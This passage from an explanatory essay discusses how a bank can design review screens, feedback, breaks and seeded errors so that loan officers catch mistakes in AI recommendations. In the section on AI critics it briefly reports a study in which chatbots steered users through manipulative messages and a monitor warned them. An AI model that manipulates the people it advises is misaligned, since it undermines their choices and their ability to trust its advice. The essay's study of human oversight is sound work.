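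This result suggests that more effort does not always mean better review. In the network task, a full explanation presumably gave people most of what they needed to check the path, much like the line drawn on the maze. Removing part of it made the check harder. A bank should therefore give officers the full explanation when it makes errors easy to see, and consider leaving a gap only if they accept the full version without reading it. People high in need for cognition gained more from explanations, so a gap may also be least helpful to the officers who most need prompting to think.

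A contrastive explanation compares the AI's recommendation with the answer the reviewer would probably have given. If most officers would approve the bakery because of its rising sales, the system could explain why it gives more weight to low reserves. In 2024, Buçinca and other colleagues tested such explanations on 628 people. Compared with ordinary explanations, they improved the decisions people later made without AI and didn't reduce accuracy while people were using it.

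That is good evidence that contrasts help people learn, but weaker evidence that they help people catch errors. Miller objects that contrastive explanations justify the machine's answer and give no reasons why the alternative might be right. When the scoring system is wrong, a contrast aimed at the officer's own view could be very likely to persuade her to abandon that view.

### Make checking cheaper than redoing the work

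The officer gains little from a summary if she has to rebuild the bakery's accounts to check it. If each figure links to the line it came from, she can check it in seconds. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a check that found half of the errors was worth $5 to her, so she would do it if it took $3 worth of her time, but not if it took $15 worth.

A check that costs less can also catch fewer errors. If she only confirms that the summary copied the figures correctly, she might find 10 percent of the errors instead of half. The check would then be worth $1 to her, and she'd be right to skip it even if it cost $3. The links should therefore lead to evidence that could show the recommendation is wrong. The software could also expose omissions by listing the parts of the file that the summary didn't use, including the accounts for the second shop.

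The maze experiments are the clearest test of this idea, because checking whether a line went through a wall took almost no effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues also use the idea to explain why other trials disagree. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance on either of two tasks. One was so easy that people could do it without help, and on the other, a law school admission test, the explanations may have been too complicated. Explanations helped in another group's experiment on open-ended questions, where finding the answer alone takes more work. This account is plausible, but Vasconcelos and colleagues developed it after seeing those results.

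A bank can test its own screens by timing officers on a sample of files. If checking a recommendation takes nearly as long as deciding without it, most officers probably won't check the recommendation properly or think the decision through themselves.

### An AI that argues the other side

A second AI could argue against each recommendation. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose such "devil's advocates" to stop people from accepting the first fluent answer. The officer would read one argument for declining the bakery and another for approving it, and would have to choose between them. Xu and colleagues report no trial with reviewers, and they warn that two similar models may only appear to disagree, because they share the same mistakes.

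A critic that objects to every recommendation, like a banner above every file, doesn't help an officer tell which ones are wrong. Suppose its objections are convincing for 80 percent of wrong recommendations and 40 percent of right ones (the numbers are invented). Among 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, it would make convincing objections to 40 wrong recommendations and 380 right ones. Fewer than one in ten of its convincing objections would be correct, and an officer who accepted most of them would reject hundreds of right recommendations.

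The closest evidence comes from the tool that monitored chatbots for manipulation. Its immediate warnings led people to follow fewer of the recommendations the chatbots steered them toward. But when Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked participants to flag manipulative messages, 80 percent never flagged any. Warnings can apparently change what people choose without making them better at spotting manipulation. The researchers also cite work in which a mistaken monitor led people away from accurate information, and an unreliable critic could do the same.

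For now, a bank should treat an AI critic as an experiment. It could first run the critic on closed files and count how often its objections are right. The bank should allow the critic to raise no objection when it finds no problem, so that an objection gives the officer information about the file.

### When better AI means less effort

A better AI can undo some of the benefit of a well-designed screen. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés, some using a better AI and others a worse one. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort, followed its recommendations more readily and made less accurate assessments than those with the worse AI, who learned to work with it and improved. The difference came mainly from experienced recruiters.

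Later evidence is consistent with this but less clear. The radiologists who used software to find blood clots rejected far fewer of its positive findings by the second year, but that may be because they had learned when it was right. Shaw and Nave's participants followed fewer wrong answers when they got pay and feedback, so a decline in effort isn't inevitable. The low-prevalence effect would also reduce the share of errors that officers catch as errors become rarer, even if they tried just as hard.

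Dell'Acqua's result raises the possibility that a bank should, in some cases, buy a worse system. Suppose the current system is wrong on 150 of 1,000 files and the officer catches half of the errors, so 75 get through. With a better system that is wrong on 100 files, more errors will get through only if her catch rate falls below 25 percent. If the better system is wrong on just 50 files, fewer errors will get through even if she stops reviewing altogether.

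So only a modest improvement can backfire, at least when the bank counts missed errors and the new errors cost no more than the old ones. Either way, the bank can keep the better system and look for other ways to keep reviewers' effort up.

### Breaks, practice and feedback

Shorter review sessions are the simplest option. An officer could review AI recommendations for half an hour, then phone applicants or visit a business before returning to the queue. Mackworth's half-hour breaks reduced the vigilance decrement, but nobody knows whether loan officers need a break that often. If the other work has to happen anyway, the main drawback is the time lost switching between tasks.

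Rotating a queue among several officers can make recurring errors harder to notice. If the scoring system starts treating annual income as monthly income, one officer who sees three strange files in a morning might notice the pattern, but three officers who see one each may all assume it's an isolated mistake. They need a shared record of which recommendations they overruled and why.

Officers can also keep their skills by deciding some cases without AI. Suppose the bank hides the recommendation on 50 of every 1,000 files. If the system is right 95 percent of the time and the officer 80 percent, she will make about 7 or 8 more mistakes on those files than the system would. The bank could avoid these mistakes by showing her the recommendation after her first decision, and it could use her first decisions to measure how accurate she is alone.

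But revealing the answer afterwards may teach her little. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people made decisions about nutrition. People who saw only the AI's explanation and had to draw their own conclusion learned more than people without AI, but those who decided first and then saw a recommendation did not. For practice, it may be better to use closed files and show the officer the evidence behind the right decision without stating the answer.

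Prompt feedback has better support than rotation or practice. It reduced the vigilance decrement in two of the three experiments by Robison and colleagues, and Shaw and Nave's participants did better when they received both feedback and pay. A bank can give prompt feedback on seeded errors because it already knows the answers, whereas it rarely learns in time whether a decision on a real loan was right. When an officer misses a seeded error, the screen could immediately show her where the evidence was.

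The bank should also give feedback on false rejections. An officer who hears only about the errors she missed will learn to reject more recommendations, including correct ones. She could get the same kind of message when she rejects a correct recommendation on a closed file, so that neither mistake seems safer than the other.

### Planting errors to hold attention

Seeded errors can measure performance. They also make errors more common, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, and give officers a reason to keep reading. Many airports project false threats onto X-ray images partly for these reasons, but that doesn't prove the practice helps screeners find real weapons.

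The closest laboratory test is *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007), which tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets. Most of them failed. When targets were rare, people changed how much evidence they needed before reporting one (their criterion), rather than becoming worse at telling targets from other items. A short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback corrected this, and people then kept a suitable criterion while targets were rare and they got no feedback.

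Whether a bank should want this change depends on what its officers are doing wrong. Take the officer with a d′ and cut-off of 1.5, who reviews 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Seeded errors might affect her in either of two ways:

| Effect of the seeded errors | Extra real errors caught | Extra right advice rejected | Extra rejections per catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| She had skipped half of the files and now reads them all | about 12 | about 32 | about 2.5 |
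| She already read every file and lowers her cut-off to 1.0 | about 10 | about 87 | about 9 |

Seeding is much more valuable when it gets her to read the documents than when it only makes her more suspicious. To see which has happened, the bank can check whether she opens more documents, and whether d′ rises or only the cut-off falls.

Seeding also takes time. The 56 planted errors in the earlier example would add more than nine hours of work at ten minutes each. A short practice session at the start of a shift may take less time. An officer could review ten closed files in 40 minutes, half of them with wrong recommendations, and get feedback after each one. This also keeps false cases away from real applicants, and officers know when they're practising, so they have less reason to feel that the bank is trying to trick them.

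The bank should still plant a few unannounced errors in officers' normal workload to measure how well they perform.

### Matching the design to the problem

These designs solve different problems, and the bank can use the measurements described earlier to find out which problem it has. If an officer has more than one problem and one of them is that she isn't reading the files, it makes sense to address that first, because her other figures mean little until she does.

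None of the trials below tested loan officers. The pairings marked "reasoning" in the last column follow from the theory or from arithmetic, and nobody has shown that they work for reviewers of AI advice.

| Problem | How the bank can recognise it | What to try | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell right from wrong | She reads the files, but d′ is low | Make errors cheap to see, and link figures to their sources | Trials by Vasconcelos and colleagues with mazes; links to bank records are reasoning |
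| | | Show evidence for and against each option | Mixed trials: a gain for Le and colleagues, none for Kornowicz |
| Does not look | Documents stay unopened | Give prompt feedback on seeded errors | Trials of feedback on puzzles and detection tasks; using it with seeded loan files is reasoning |
| | | Shorten turns and cut the number of files | Trials of breaks on watching tasks; reasoning for loan files |
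| Looks but defers | She gives up right first answers after seeing wrong advice | Replace the recommendation with evidence or a question | Mixed trials of both |
| | | Add an AI critic | Reasoning |
| Rejects too much | She rejects many right recommendations, and her cut-off is below the best one | Give feedback on false rejections, and show how often this kind of recommendation is right | Reasoning |
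| | | Remove blanket warnings and send rejections to a second officer | Reasoning |
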